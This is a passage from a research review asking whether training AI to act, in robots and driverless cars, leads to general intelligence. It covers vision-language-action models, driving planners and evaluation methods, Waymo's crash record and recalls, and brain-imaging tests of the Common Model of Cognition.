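The sample sizes make this result less surprising. Each model's SimplerEnv score came from 96 trials, so a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 10 points either way, and the nine models' scores spanned only 16 points. Calvin used 1,000 task sequences. General ability may therefore matter more than the SimplerEnv results suggest. But model size made little difference even on Calvin, where a Qwen model with 2 billion parameters did slightly better than one with 30 billion.

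The same study found large effects from two other changes. Starting without any web training cut one Qwen model's Calvin score from 4.1 to 1.8. Keeping its vision component fixed during robot training cut the score to 2.8, while fixing the part that represents words made little difference. Image features good enough for describing a mug on a table may not locate the handle precisely enough for a robot to grasp it. To check this, Zhang and colleagues first trained a model's vision component to predict movements from real robot images. Success in SimplerEnv then rose from 28% to 46%, even though they kept the component fixed after that training.

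Researchers disagree about whether training on "embodied" question answering improves robot control. Zhang and colleagues trained models to judge distances, point at objects and answer questions about robot recordings. The models got better at those exercises, but none became a better controller. *Vlaser* (2025) likewise warns that higher scores on reasoning tests may not carry over to robot control. However, *RLDX-1 Technical Report* (2026) reports that training on questions about its own robot's observations improved manipulation. Before this training, the model had given little weight to the robot's body and the target object. Questions closer to the robot's actual job are more likely to help, though these studies also differ in many other ways.

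A robot may not need a full vision-language model for tasks it has already practised. *Decoupling Vision, Language, and Action for Efficient Multi-Task Robot Policies* (2026) replaced the model with two smaller networks, one for images and one for text. The resulting policy succeeded in 55.6% of trials on 18 simulated kitchen tasks, compared with 56.9% and 54.6% for two leading models. *LiLa-WAM* (2026) compared a small vision network with a vision-language model more than three times the size of LiLa-WAM's whole system. When both took instructions in words, the small network scored 61.4% and the vision-language model 61.0%. *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations* (2026) found that language helped only when the image left the goal ambiguous. These results are consistent with RT-2's, in which web knowledge made no difference on familiar tasks.

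Most of these models are small by current standards. *ScaleVLA* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared vision-language models from 2 billion to 552 billion parameters, keeping each one fixed and training the same kind of action network on top of it. With five recordings per task, success on one set of simulated tasks rose from 39% for the smallest model to 77% for the largest. On LIBERO-PRO, the altered tasks that had exposed memorised movements in earlier models, the largest model succeeded 45% of the time and the others at most 31%.

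On LIBERO-PRO, performance did not rise steadily from 2 billion to 32 billion parameters. The jump came with the largest model, which also belonged to a different family and received more than twice as many tokens for each observation, so size alone may not explain the jump. The team may also have handicapped the small models by keeping every model fixed, given what Zhang and colleagues found about vision. In a test on a real robot, the largest model plugged in a charger in 9 of 10 attempts and a 2-billion-parameter model in 4 of 10. If the two were equally good, a gap that large would arise about 6% of the time. A smaller model with earlier robot training succeeded in 8 of 10.

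General models can also direct a robot without any robot training. *MotorMind* (2026) used a general vision-language model to direct a simulated arm, with software to help it plan and check its progress. Replacing a Qwen model with OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol raised the success rate from 67% to 83%. *VRBench* (2026) found a correlation of 0.93 between such models' scores on a written test of manipulation ability and their success in simulation. Models taking that test must give the positions and motions a robot would need, so it is much closer to the job than a general quiz.

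General knowledge therefore improves acting, mainly when robot recordings are scarce or the scene is unfamiliar. But in these experiments that knowledge comes from the web, and the robot architecture only uses it. The sufficiency claim needs evidence of the reverse effect, in which acting improves general knowledge.

### What robot training does to other abilities

*A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Zolna and colleagues, 2022) describes Gato, a single DeepMind network of 1.2 billion parameters trained to play Atari games, caption photographs, chat and stack blocks with a real robot arm. About 85% of its training data came from games and control tasks. Gato scored at least half as well as a specialist program on more than 450 of 604 control tasks, but its conversation was rudimentary and often wrong.

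To test whether learning transferred between tasks, the team kept four tasks out of the training data and then let smaller versions of Gato learn them from a few examples. Earlier training on all the other data helped most with balancing a pole and with a simulated assembly task. Earlier training on images and text alone did not help with pole balancing and made assembly worse, although it helped in a maze with realistic pictures. In Atari boxing, a network with no earlier training did best. The experiment tested whether other data improves control, but not whether training on control improves conversation or reasoning. Two years later, *Jack of All Trades, Master of Some, a Multi-Purpose Transformer Agent* (2024), which describes a similar agent, still reported no known demonstration of transfer between such different domains.

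PaLM-E allows a comparison in the right direction, because its team ran 21 language tests before and after training it on images and robot tasks:

| Size of the language model | Text generation before | Text generation after | Relative change | Change in language understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 32.4 | 4.1 | −87% | −15% |
| 62 billion | 47.8 | 18.4 | −62% | −4% |
| 540 billion | 53.8 | 51.7 | −4% | +0.4% |

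The smallest model lost most of its ability to answer questions in free text, and the largest lost very little. The 0.4% gain in understanding is too small to be evidence of improvement. Robot data made up less than a tenth of the training mixture, so the table cannot show how much of the loss or gain came from learning to act.

Later studies isolated the effect of robot training and found a larger loss. *TwinBrainVLA* (2026) tested a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters on POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about whether particular objects appear in a picture. The model's score fell from 88.87% to 0.04% after training on robot recordings alone. Guessing would get about half of the questions right, so a score near zero suggests that the model no longer gave usable answers. It may still have been able to recognise the objects. Mixing in one ordinary image question for every robot example did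 not prevent the decline.

Engineers have several ways to limit this forgetting. The simplest is to leave the language model unchanged and train only the parts around it, but Driess and colleagues found that this sometimes made PaLM-E worse at robot tasks. Hancock, Wu and colleagues (*Actions as Language*, 2025) describe each movement in ordinary words, so that the robot data resembles the data the model was first trained on. A small adjustment to the model's weights is then enough to train it to control the robot.

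Aissi, Sigaud and colleagues (2026), in *Bring Back Language to Actions*, repair a model after it has forgotten. They subtract the original weights from the robot model's weights, split the difference into separate components and decide how much of each to keep:

merged weights = original weights + α₁ × component 1 + α₂ × component 2 + …

Each α lies between 0 and 1. If every α is 0, the result is the original model, and if every α is 1, it is the robot model. The team adjusted these values to preserve both language and movement, starting from the PaliGemma model and the robot model π0.5, which is based on it:

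| Test | PaliGemma | π0.5 | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about photographs | 53.8% | 8.2% | 48.7% |
| Questions about the state of objects in robot scenes | 44.4% | 8.8% | 32.3% |
| Spatial questions about robot scenes | 21.7% | 0% | 17.3% |
| Simulated tasks with different goals | 0% | 90.0% | 88.1% |

One network of the same size can evidently hold both sets of abilities, so forgetting results from the training method and is not an unavoidable part of learning to act. But the merged model did worse than the original on every language test, including questions about the kind of scene in which the robot model had learned to move. If a model learned something general about objects and space from acting, one might expect it to do better on those questions.

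Forgetting is milder when the new training is also on robot tasks. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) reports that these models largely retain earlier skills as they learn new ones. This retention makes it easier to keep adding skills to one robot, but does not show that those skills help with anything else.

The most encouraging results come from computer games. In *Play to Generalize* (2025), Xie and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a vision-language model on simple games such as Snake. The model then did better on mathematics problems with diagrams and on university-level questions, though its new training included neither. This shows transfer from acting to reasoning, but the model reasoned in words before each move and may have practised that more than anything specific to action. Gains of this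 kind also need careful controls, because Shao and colleagues found in *Spurious Rewards* (2025) that a related model improved greatly at mathematics even when its rewards were random.

There is therefore almost no direct evidence that training a robot or a car improves general reasoning. Most of the robot studies measure how much of its earlier ability a model keeps. A proper test would train one copy of a model on robot recordings and another on an equal amount of other new material, then compare them on tasks unrelated to movement. None of the robot experiments described here makes this comparison. They neither support nor refute the sufficiency claim, and its defenders cannot cite even a small measured gain of the kind the claim requires.

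### Modules and plans in driving

Driving is a better field for comparing architectures because researchers can test very different designs in the same traffic. The paper introducing UniAD, an influential driving system, won the best-paper award at a leading computer vision conference in 2023. UniAD has separate parts for tracking road users, mapping lanes, forecasting movement, predicting which areas will be occupied and planning a path. Training adjusts all the parts together, and they exchange lists of learned numbers instead of fixed labels.

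Hu and colleagues tested UniAD on nuScenes, a dataset of short drives recorded in Boston and Singapore. When they trained the planner without the other parts, about 0.8% of its planned paths hit something. With all the parts, this fell to about 0.4%. The other parts helped, but they also gave the system more to learn from, because each was trained on its own set of correct answers.

A later system, PARA-Drive (2024), suggests that what the parts learned in training mattered more than the order in which they were connected. Weng and colleagues trained similar parts in parallel, with each drawing on the same image features rather than on another part's results. They could then switch off everything except the planner during driving, which made the system nearly three times faster without making its plans worse. Learning to map lanes can therefore improve a driving system even if the finished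 system has no lane-mapping part.

Waymo's EMMA (2024) uses one model, built on Gemini, for almost every driving task. It takes camera images and writes the car's future positions as text, and it can also describe objects and lanes. Hwang, Xu and colleagues found that training it on all these tasks together improved results by up to 5.5% over models trained on a single task. Having it first write down the important objects and a driving decision improved planning by 6.7%. These scores came from recorded drives. EMMA could handle only a few images at a time and could not use lidar or radar.

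Nvidia also tested written reasoning in simulation with Alpamayo-R1, a model released in 2025 that writes a short explanation of what the car should do and why, after which a second network produces the path. Compared with a version that produced only the path, it was up to 12% more accurate in difficult recorded situations. In simulation, it left the road 35% less often and had 25% fewer close encounters. This is good evidence that explanations help, though the model was also trained on labels about causes that the path-only version lacked. Further training made its actions agree with its explanations 37% more often, so before that training the explanations were an unreliable guide to what the car would do.

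Robots provide a cruder test of explicit planning. In *MotorMind*, removing the planner reduced the success rate from 67% to zero. The rate was 37% without the ability to replan after a failure and 60% without a separate progress check. These percentages are consistent with 30 trials per version; if so, the progress check made a difference of only two trials. The fall to zero shows that this system depends on its planner, but not that a network trained to work without one would fail. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* argues that enlarging such networks cannot be enough and that robots need a loop of planning, acting and checking. The effect of replanning supports the usefulness of such a loop, but showing that larger networks cannot be enough would require a comparison with much larger ones.

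The most surprising result for advocates of learning was that Dauner and colleagues won the 2023 nuPlan challenge with a system based mainly on hand-written rules. The challenge gives planners a map and the positions of other road users, so it tests planning without perception. The winning system follows the centre of the lane and considers 15 options, which combine five speeds with three positions across the lane. It simulates four seconds of driving for each option, scores the results for safety, progress and comfort, and chooses the best. Albus built much the same cycle of proposing, predicting and scoring into every layer of 4D/RCS.

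The team compared several planners on more than a thousand scenarios, with scores out of 100:

| Planner | Match with recorded human driving | Driving in simulation with reacting traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Simple rule for following the car ahead | 38 | 77 |
| Small neural network | 86 | 54 |
| Rules with 15 simulated options | 42 | 92 |
| Those rules plus a small network (the winner) | 84 | 92 |

In the winning system, the network changed only the part of the path more than two seconds ahead. The car replans long before it reaches that part, so the change had almost no effect on how it drove, but doubled the score for resembling a human driver.

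The result shows that a good explicit planner can beat networks trained to imitate people, but it is weaker evidence that rules are better in general. The planner's scoring rule closely resembled the challenge's own, an advantage it would not have on real roads. Hallgarten and colleagues (2024) later added crash sites, jaywalking pedestrians and similar problems to nuPlan scenes, and neither rule-based nor learned planners could drive through them safely.

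Networks have also caught up by practising instead of imitating. In *CaRL* (2025), Jaeger and colleagues trained a network by reinforcement learning on 500 million samples of simulated driving, with a simple reward for completing the route. It scored about 91 on the same nuPlan scenarios. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues at Apple (2025) let simulated cars learn by driving among copies of themselves for 1.6 billion kilometres. Their network beat earlier systems on three driving tests, including one built from real recordings, although it was trained without human driving data. Sutton's argument predicts this pattern. However, both networks received exact positions from the simulator, so they avoided the difficulty of working from camera images.

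### Why recorded drives and simulation disagree

On nuPlan, open-loop and closed-loop tests can give very different results. In an open-loop test, the planner proposes a path from a recorded moment but never controls the car. Its score depends on how far that path is from the one the human driver took. In a closed-loop test, a simulator carries out the planner's decisions, and the planner has to deal with the consequences.

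A planner can have a low average error and still fail in the moments that matter. Suppose a test contains 100 recorded moments, and the human driver carries on in 95 and brakes in five. Planner A always carries on, which causes five crashes. It misses the human path by 0.2 metres in the 95 ordinary moments and by 4 metres in the other five, so its average error is 0.39 metres. Planner B brakes whenever it should but is always half a metre to one side, so it gets a worse score, with an average error of 0.5 metres.

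Errors also build up only when the planner is driving. A car with a one-degree heading error will be almost 0.9 metres off course after 50 metres. An open-loop test keeps putting the car back where the human driver was, so the planner never has to recover from its errors.

A network can even do well without using images of the road. If the recorded car has already begun to slow, the network can predict that it will keep slowing. In closed-loop driving, no one else starts the braking, so the network may never brake. Zhai and colleagues (2023) showed this weakness on nuScenes with a small network that received the car's recent motion but no camera images. Its distance errors matched those of systems that used cameras. Li and colleagues (2024) found that about three-quarters of nuScenes consists of driving straight ahead, which makes this shortcut especially effective. The distance scores of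 UniAD and EMMA on nuScenes are therefore weak evidence of how well either would drive.

Bench2Drive, a closed-loop test with 220 short simulated routes, showed in 2024 that a lower open-loop error doesn't guarantee better driving. UniAD had an average open-loop error of 0.73 metres and successfully completed 16% of the routes. A simpler system called TCP had an error of 1.70 metres, more than twice as large, but completed 30%. TCP had also learned from the internal features of an expert driving program, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of architecture.

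By the end of 2025, Nguyen and colleagues had raised the average score on this test, which combines progress with penalties for violations, to about 95 out of 100, compared with 46 for UniAD. Their network, a new version of a fairly simple design called TransFuser, learned from recordings of a rule-based driver that read exact positions from the simulator. Much of the improvement came from preventing the rule-based driver from reacting to things the network's sensors could not detect. The best network was partly a product of a hand-designed planner, so the choice between separate modules and a single network is less clear than it first appears.

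Open-loop results are still useful for comparing similar systems. In 2025, Baniodeh and colleagues at Waymo found that as they enlarged one kind of network and gave it more data, its predictions and its closed-loop driving improved together. Simulators also have weaknesses. The reactive cars in nuPlan follow a simple rule for keeping their distance, and the winning planner extended the same rule.

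No design has consistently performed best in these tests. Explicit planning works well when training data is limited or covers only ordinary driving, but large amounts of practice can replace much of it. The results moderately support the shared-principles claim, because prediction and planning are repeatedly useful, though successful systems do not always have a separate part for either. All the comparisons involve driving, so they are not evidence for or against the sufficiency claim.

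### Effects that appear only at larger scale

Results from a small model can be misleading about a larger one. Multimodal training badly damaged the language ability of the smallest PaLM-E but barely affected that of the largest. Researchers can seldom afford to repeat an ablation at full size. For example, the 5-billion-parameter RT-2 failed without web training, but the 55-billion-parameter version was not tested that way.

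*Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) examines whether a robot can learn from videos of people doing housework. The team recorded 14 hours of video from head-mounted cameras and tracked the people's hands, so that the movements could serve as training examples alongside robot recordings. The videos showed something the robot recordings lacked, such as a new home or eggs being sorted by colour.

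For a version of π0.5 with broad earlier training, the videos raised success at tidying a spice rack in a new home from 32% to 71% and accuracy at sorting eggs from 57% to 78%. The team then repeated the experiment with models whose earlier robot training had covered less variety. The videos brought no benefit to models with none or only a quarter of that variety. The benefit was clear at three-quarters and largest when the earlier training also included many other types of robot. A laboratory with a small collection of recordings could have run a careful ablation and wrongly concluded that robots cannot learn from such videos.

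A possible explanation is that the models' internal representations of human and robot movements, which were separate in models with little earlier training, overlapped more as the variety of training increased. Both kinds of data still concerned hands moving household objects, so this is transfer between human and robot bodies, not to unrelated tasks such as arithmetic.

A defender of the sufficiency claim could still argue that acting will begin to improve general reasoning once robot training is large and varied enough, and present ablations cannot rule that out. The closest evidence of a trend comes from PaLM-E, where the harm to language shrank to almost nothing as the model grew. If that trend continued, a larger model would keep what it already knew. None of these experiments has tested the further assumption that it would also start to learn general reasoning from robot training.

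## What the record of driverless cars shows

Researchers can compare designs using simulators and recorded drives, but they can test the claim that driving as well as a person takes general intelligence only on public roads. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers through ordinary traffic, and US rules require their operators to report crashes, so there is a record to check the claim against.

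### Driving as a measure of general intelligence

In *AGI Has Been Delayed* (2019), Rodney Brooks used driverless cars to argue that general intelligence was a long way off. He reasoned that a machine with human-level general intelligence ought to be able to drive, so driving is a "lower bound" on such intelligence. Chris Urmson, who had worked on Boss and then led Google's self-driving project, had just said that driverless cars would spread over the next 30 to 50 years. Brooks took this as an estimate for "level 5" cars, which can drive on any road at any time, and concluded that general intelligence would take at least as long, and perhaps much longer.

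The test claim, by contrast, is that the ability to drive implies general intelligence. Brooks wrote that a self-driving car does not need human-level general intelligence, and when a reader suggested that level 5 would take an almost complete AGI, he replied that he was not so sure. A car that drove safely but could do nothing else would therefore refute the test claim without contradicting Brooks's premise.

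His conclusion about dates is less well supported than the premise. Urmson's estimate of decades included time for manufacturing, regulation and customer adoption as well as software, and a program could be able to drive long before anyone allowed it on every road. The estimate also assumed that people would do the engineering, but a general AI could do much of it if it arrived first.

Others have argued that general intelligence is easier to achieve than robotaxis. They define general intelligence as software that can replace a remote worker in any job done at a computer, and success for robotaxis as a million ordinary rides a day with nobody monitoring the cars and ready to take over. A driving network has to run on a computer that the car can carry and power, whereas a company can enlarge an office assistant by buying more chips for a data centre. A driving error can kill someone, while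 a typing error in an email does little harm, so regulators are also stricter about driving. And AI might automate AI research before it masters driving, then help to design the cars.

Remote work involves far more skills than driving, so some of them are probably harder than anything on the road. The point about errors still seems right, though, and it weakens both sides' use of cars to estimate how far away broad intelligence is. If driving is hard mainly because it demands extreme reliability, slow progress on cars is weak evidence for any such estimate.

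Brooks's short-term forecasts have a mixed record. He doubted that driverless cars would appear within a few years, but Waymo opened its service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. He was right that Tesla would have no driverless taxis by the end of 2020, and that the industry would not have tens of thousands of them by 2021. Waymo's entire fleet was still only 4,488 cars in November 2026, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Each car would have to give more than 220 rides a day for the fleet to reach a million rides a day.

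Whether level 5 driving needs general intelligence is a separate dispute. *Is full self-driving an AGI-complete problem?*, a forum discussion, opens with the argument that driving takes more than following lanes when other people behave unpredictably or with hostile intent. Someone may pose as a road worker to steal cargo, or may box the car in or stand in front of it to delay it. One commenter asks what a human driver would do about a person standing in the road, since people don't handle that especially well either. Another points out that a driver's decisions take a few seconds, so much of what a general intelligence could do isn't needed. The replies are persuasive about ordinary driving, but less so about the fake road worker, because spotting an impostor takes knowledge of how real road workers behave.

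### How safe the cars are

Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares its crashes with those of people driving in the same places:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
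| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Airbag opened in the vehicle being counted | 0.05 | 1.06 | −95% |

The human figures come from police crash records and official estimates of miles driven. Waymo excludes freeways from them and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, because busy districts have more crashes per mile. It also counts the vehicles involved in crashes rather than the crashes themselves. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had one in 100. A taxi operator knows only its own cars' mileage, so comparing its crash rate with human crashes per mile would make its cars look about twice as dangerous as they are.

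Drivers also fail to report about 32% of injury crashes to the police, and Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for this. Without the adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6 instead of 3.77, and Waymo's advantage would shrink from 82% to about 74%.

The best outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American car insurers fund. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, examined crashes from 2021 to 2024. Operators had to report even trivial contact, so the three researchers read each description and asked whether a reasonable person would have told the police. They counted 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles. People in the same areas had 900,509 in about 222 billion miles. With miles in millions, the comparison is

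rate ratio = (64 ÷ 50) ÷ (900,509 ÷ 222,000) = 1.28 ÷ 4.06 ≈ 0.32

Waymo's rate was thus 68% lower. Small counts vary by chance, and a standard approximation gives the uncertainty in the logarithm of the ratio:

standard error ≈ √(1/64 + 1/900,509) ≈ 0.125

The 95% interval runs from 0.32 ÷ e^(1.96 × 0.125) to 0.32 × e^(1.96 × 0.125), or from 0.25 to 0.40. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from having only 64 Waymo crashes, so a larger sample of human driving would hardly narrow the interval.

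The researchers' judgement about which crashes to count affects the result more than chance does. Waymo reported 372 driverless crashes that fitted the study, and counting all of them would give 7.4 per million miles, well above the human rate. But Waymo's advantage would disappear only if the team had wrongly excluded about 139 of the 308 crashes it considered too minor. An error that large is unlikely, especially since the team counted doubtful cases against Waymo.

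The results for individual cities are less certain. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 3% higher in Austin, but the Austin figure rests on two crashes. The study also recorded no deaths, which would not be unusual for human drivers either. Over 50 million miles, they would be involved in about 1.1 fatal crashes on average, with a one-in-three chance of none. Waymo does not yet compare deaths separately because it has driven too few miles.

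Waymo's advantage in injuries is partly due to empty cars. In 31 of the 64 crashes, nobody was in the Waymo car. Empty cars cannot explain the airbag figures, because airbags open whether or not anyone is inside.

No similar comparison exists for Waymo's main rivals. Teoh and colleagues had to restrict theirs to Waymo because other operators publish little or no mileage. Tesla began carrying passengers in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in each car, and started giving some rides without one in January 2026. Baidu, the largest Chinese operator, reported about 250,000 driverless rides a week in October 2025, but the US crash reports do not cover its cars in China.

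### Failures around buses, children and road closures

Crash rates don't count mistakes that happen not to hurt anyone. In most of the United States, drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm, because children may be crossing. In September 2025, a Waymo car slowed to 5 mph for such a bus, then drove on before the arm had folded back. Waymo gave the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it submitted to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle-safety regulator.

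Waymo's software had long included a rule for keeping out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. A release in August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. Afterwards, it sometimes calculated that the car was holding up a stopped school bus, and the rule for making way overrode the requirement to stay stopped. Perception had worked well enough for the car to stop, but the prediction was wrong and so was the order of priorities. A person who understood why the bus had stopped could make the same wrong prediction and still wait, because a child's safety matters more than a delayed bus.

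In November 2025 Waymo installed an update that gave higher priority to staying stopped for school buses. The company knew of 12 police citations and no collisions. The Austin school district had documented 19 violations, and Michigan Public (2025) describes one in which a car drove past while a student was still in the road. Five of the 19 came after Waymo had written to reassure the district about its software, as Transport Topics reports in *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. Waymo didn't finish installing the update until almost two weeks after that letter, so some of the cars in those five violations may not have had it.

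The update did not end the problem. On 12 January 2026 an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus that was picking up students. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the US transport accident investigator, the software sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past. Five human drivers also passed the bus. In this case the software correctly stopped the car and detected its own uncertainty, and the remote worker made the error.

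In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had been adequate. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after Waymo finished installing the update. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Waymo's cars were driving many more miles by 2026, so a higher count need not mean a higher rate. Still, the later incidents suggest that the faulty prediction was not the only cause.

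A crash on 23 January 2026 resembled the example of the ball and the hidden child. A Waymo car hit and slightly injured a nine-year-old who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica. By Waymo's account, the car detected the child and braked very quickly, slowing from 17 mph to below 6 mph before the impact. Waymo estimated, using its own model, that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph.

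But Waymo's comparison assumes that a human driver would also have been going 17 mph. Braking distance rises with the square of speed, so a car going just under 16 mph could have stopped completely in the distance this one took to slow from 17 to 6 mph. NHTSA opened an investigation that includes whether the car was cautious enough for a street beside a school at drop-off time. If it was not, it failed to anticipate a child whom no sensor had yet detected.

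In six events in April 2026, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing freeway ramps and into planned construction zones. On a single day in May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones that a human driver would understand to mark a closed lane, however wide the gaps between them. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo says that the software either failed to recognise the construction zone or gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. So perception failed in some cases and planning in others.

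Waymo stopped or restricted freeway driving, changed the software's priorities, and improved the cars' recognition of construction zones. It also made them slow down when they might be in one. Waymo resumed freeway service on 25 June, but by November California's motor vehicle department had barred the cars from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety". The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* reports that the department acted because three cars had driven into construction zones near Burlingame and another had tried to get past a police car that was deliberately holding back traffic.

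Days later Waymo announced two more recalls. One concerned closed freeway lanes. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from that problem and was still working on a remedy. Rivers reports that the other concerned cars that did not stay stopped when a police officer was directing traffic by hand. In both situations, a car can follow the normal rules of the road and still do the wrong thing, because temporary instructions override those rules.

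### Remote workers, maps and limited service areas

A power cut that put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco on 20 December 2025 showed how much the cars can depend on people. Waymo's software already correctly treated dark signals as four-way stops, and the cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dark signals that day. But the software sometimes sent requests for a remote worker to confirm that it was safe to proceed. So many requests arrived at once that some cars waited in the road and made the congestion worse. Waymo responded by giving the cars information about power cuts so that they could proceed with less checking.

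Remote workers generally answer questions and suggest what to do while the software keeps driving. Waymo describes this as help with context in difficult or unusual situations, and says it has been part of the design from the start. In early 2026, the company told a US senator that it had about 70 such workers on duty at a time for about 3,000 cars. That is one worker for every 43 cars, too few to do much of the driving.

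Cruise, the driverless-taxi company owned by General Motors, needed more help. The New York Times reported in 2023 that its staff intervened every 2.5 to 5 miles. Cruise stopped its driverless service that October, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. A car that needs help every few miles may look as independent to a passenger as one that needs it once a week, so crash rates and mileage alone are a poor guide to how much of the intelligence is in the software.

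Waymo also maps a city's lanes, kerbs, signs and traffic lights in detail before it opens a service there, so the software doesn't have to work out the layout of an unfamiliar junction while approaching it. A closed ramp or a row of cones is hard partly because the permanent layout no longer applies. Waymo addressed the freeway failures partly by improving its advance information about planned roadworks, which leaves the software less to interpret than a visiting human driver would have.

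Waymo also chooses where its cars drive, and the cities in its safety comparison get little snow. Nearly half of the Waymo crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted were on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, compared with about 8% of the human crashes. This suggests that the Waymo cars and the human drivers used different mixes of roads, even after the study excluded freeways. When its cars repeatedly fail on one kind of road, Waymo can withdraw the whole fleet from it while engineers look for the cause.

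The safety figures can still be a fair measure of the service, which combines software, maps, remote workers and carefully chosen routes. People supply much of the flexibility in that combination, so its success is weaker evidence of generality than the software's mileage suggests.

### Whether safe driving took general intelligence

Safe driving has not required general intelligence on the streets that Waymo serves. Its cars crash much less often than people do, and no one has shown that their software can do anything except drive. These facts refute the test claim if "as well as a person" means as safely on the same streets.

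Software that monitors every direction all the time can be safer than a human driver while understanding much less. Many human crashes happen because the driver is drunk, tired or looking at a phone, and general intelligence doesn't prevent any of these. At the average human rate, Waymo's cars would have had about 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions over the distance they drove, but they had 15. The improvement was much smaller for rear-end injury crashes, with 88 instead of an expected 169, partly because careful driving cannot stop other vehicles from hitting the car.

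A defender can still maintain the claim for level 5, and the failures give this version some support. Responding correctly to buses, cones and police officers requires understanding why they are there, and engineers have had to return to the same problems after their first fixes. But five human drivers went past the school bus in Austin, so general intelligence does not guarantee the correct response. More examples and better rules may solve these problems one at a time, as they have solved many others.

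Knowledge from Gemini also complicates this test. If it helps later cars handle road closures, their success might mean that unrestricted driving needs broad knowledge, but it wouldn't show that the cars gained that knowledge by learning to drive.

Driving software has transferred most clearly to driving in other settings. Waymo uses its software in several cities and is moving it to a new vehicle, the Ojai, which Waymo (2026) planned to introduce in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Las Vegas. Tesla aims to go beyond vehicles. One contributor to *Is full self-driving an AGI-complete problem?* recalls Elon Musk saying that Optimus, the company's humanoid robot, would run on basically the same AI as its cars. Sharing computers, cameras and training methods would save engineers a lot of work, but it would not show that driving data helps a robot work in a kitchen. Testing that would require comparing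 robots trained with and without driving data.

The cars' lack of other skills is only weak evidence against the sufficiency claim. Their software can only steer, brake, accelerate and signal, so it could not show an ability to sort laundry or keep accounts even if training had produced the beginnings of one.

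## Brain imaging tests of the Common Model of Cognition

The shared-principles claim would be much more plausible if useful machines and human brains shared an organisation. Several brain imaging studies have looked for such a match by testing the Common Model of Cognition, the consensus outline of a human-like mind.

### From three architectures to one model

John Laird, Christian Lebiere and Paul Rosenbloom published the model in 2017, at first calling it a "standard model of the mind" after the standard model of particle physics. Laird had worked on the Soar architecture, Lebiere on ACT-R, which reproduces how quickly and accurately people perform in psychology experiments, and Rosenbloom on Sigma, which reasons with probabilities. The three architectures had come to divide up the mind in similar ways, so the researchers wrote down what they agreed on and left gaps elsewhere.

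The model has five components, defined by what they do. Researchers later matched each one to a part of the brain, as Wapstra, Ketola and colleagues (2022) describe in *Increased Basal Ganglia Modulatory Effective Connectivity Observed in Resting-State fMRI*:

| Component | Function | Brain region |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Turns input from the senses into objects and events | Visual, auditory and other sensory cortex |
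| Working memory | Holds the current situation and goals | Prefrontal cortex |
| Long-term memory | Stores facts and experiences | Hippocampus and nearby temporal lobe |
| Procedural memory | Stores skills and selects the next action | Basal ganglia, deep in the brain |
| Action | Controls movement | Motor cortex |

Suppose a cook sees a pot boiling over. Perception puts this fact into working memory. Procedural memory has a rule for turning down the heat, but the cook also needs to know which knob to turn, so another rule requests that information from long-term memory. Once the answer is in working memory, the first rule can send a command to the hand. The model works in cycles, each of which selects one action and takes about 50 milliseconds in people. Nearly everything passes through working memory, although a direct link from perception to action allows faster responses.

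The agreement between the three architectures is weaker evidence than it sounds because they have shared origins. Rosenbloom created Soar with Laird and Allen Newell before starting Sigma, and ACT-R's if-then rules also go back to Newell's work. Bello and Bringsjord (2017), in *Two Problems Afflicting the Search for a Standard Model of the Mind*, doubt that the architectures agree as much as the diagram suggests. For example, Soar's working memory has no fixed limit, whereas each of ACT-R's buffers holds one item. Bello and Bringsjord want a proof that the architectures can represent the same knowledge, starting with a fact as simple as that any number times one equals itself. An outline can be useful without such a proof, but very different machines could fit it.

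The model is also still changing. In *A Proposal for Extending the Common Model of Cognition to Emotion*, Rosenbloom, Laird and colleagues (2024) propose two new modules, one for emotion and one for assessing the system's own thinking. In *A Proposal to Extend the Common Model of Cognition with Metacognition*, Laird, Lebiere and colleagues (2025) propose a way to support metacognition, or reasoning about one's own thinking, without new modules. They would add reports from every module to working memory about its state, for instance that a search of long-term memory has failed. The system would also keep a record of past episodes, and working memory could hold imagined situations, labelled so that the system does not mistake them for the present.

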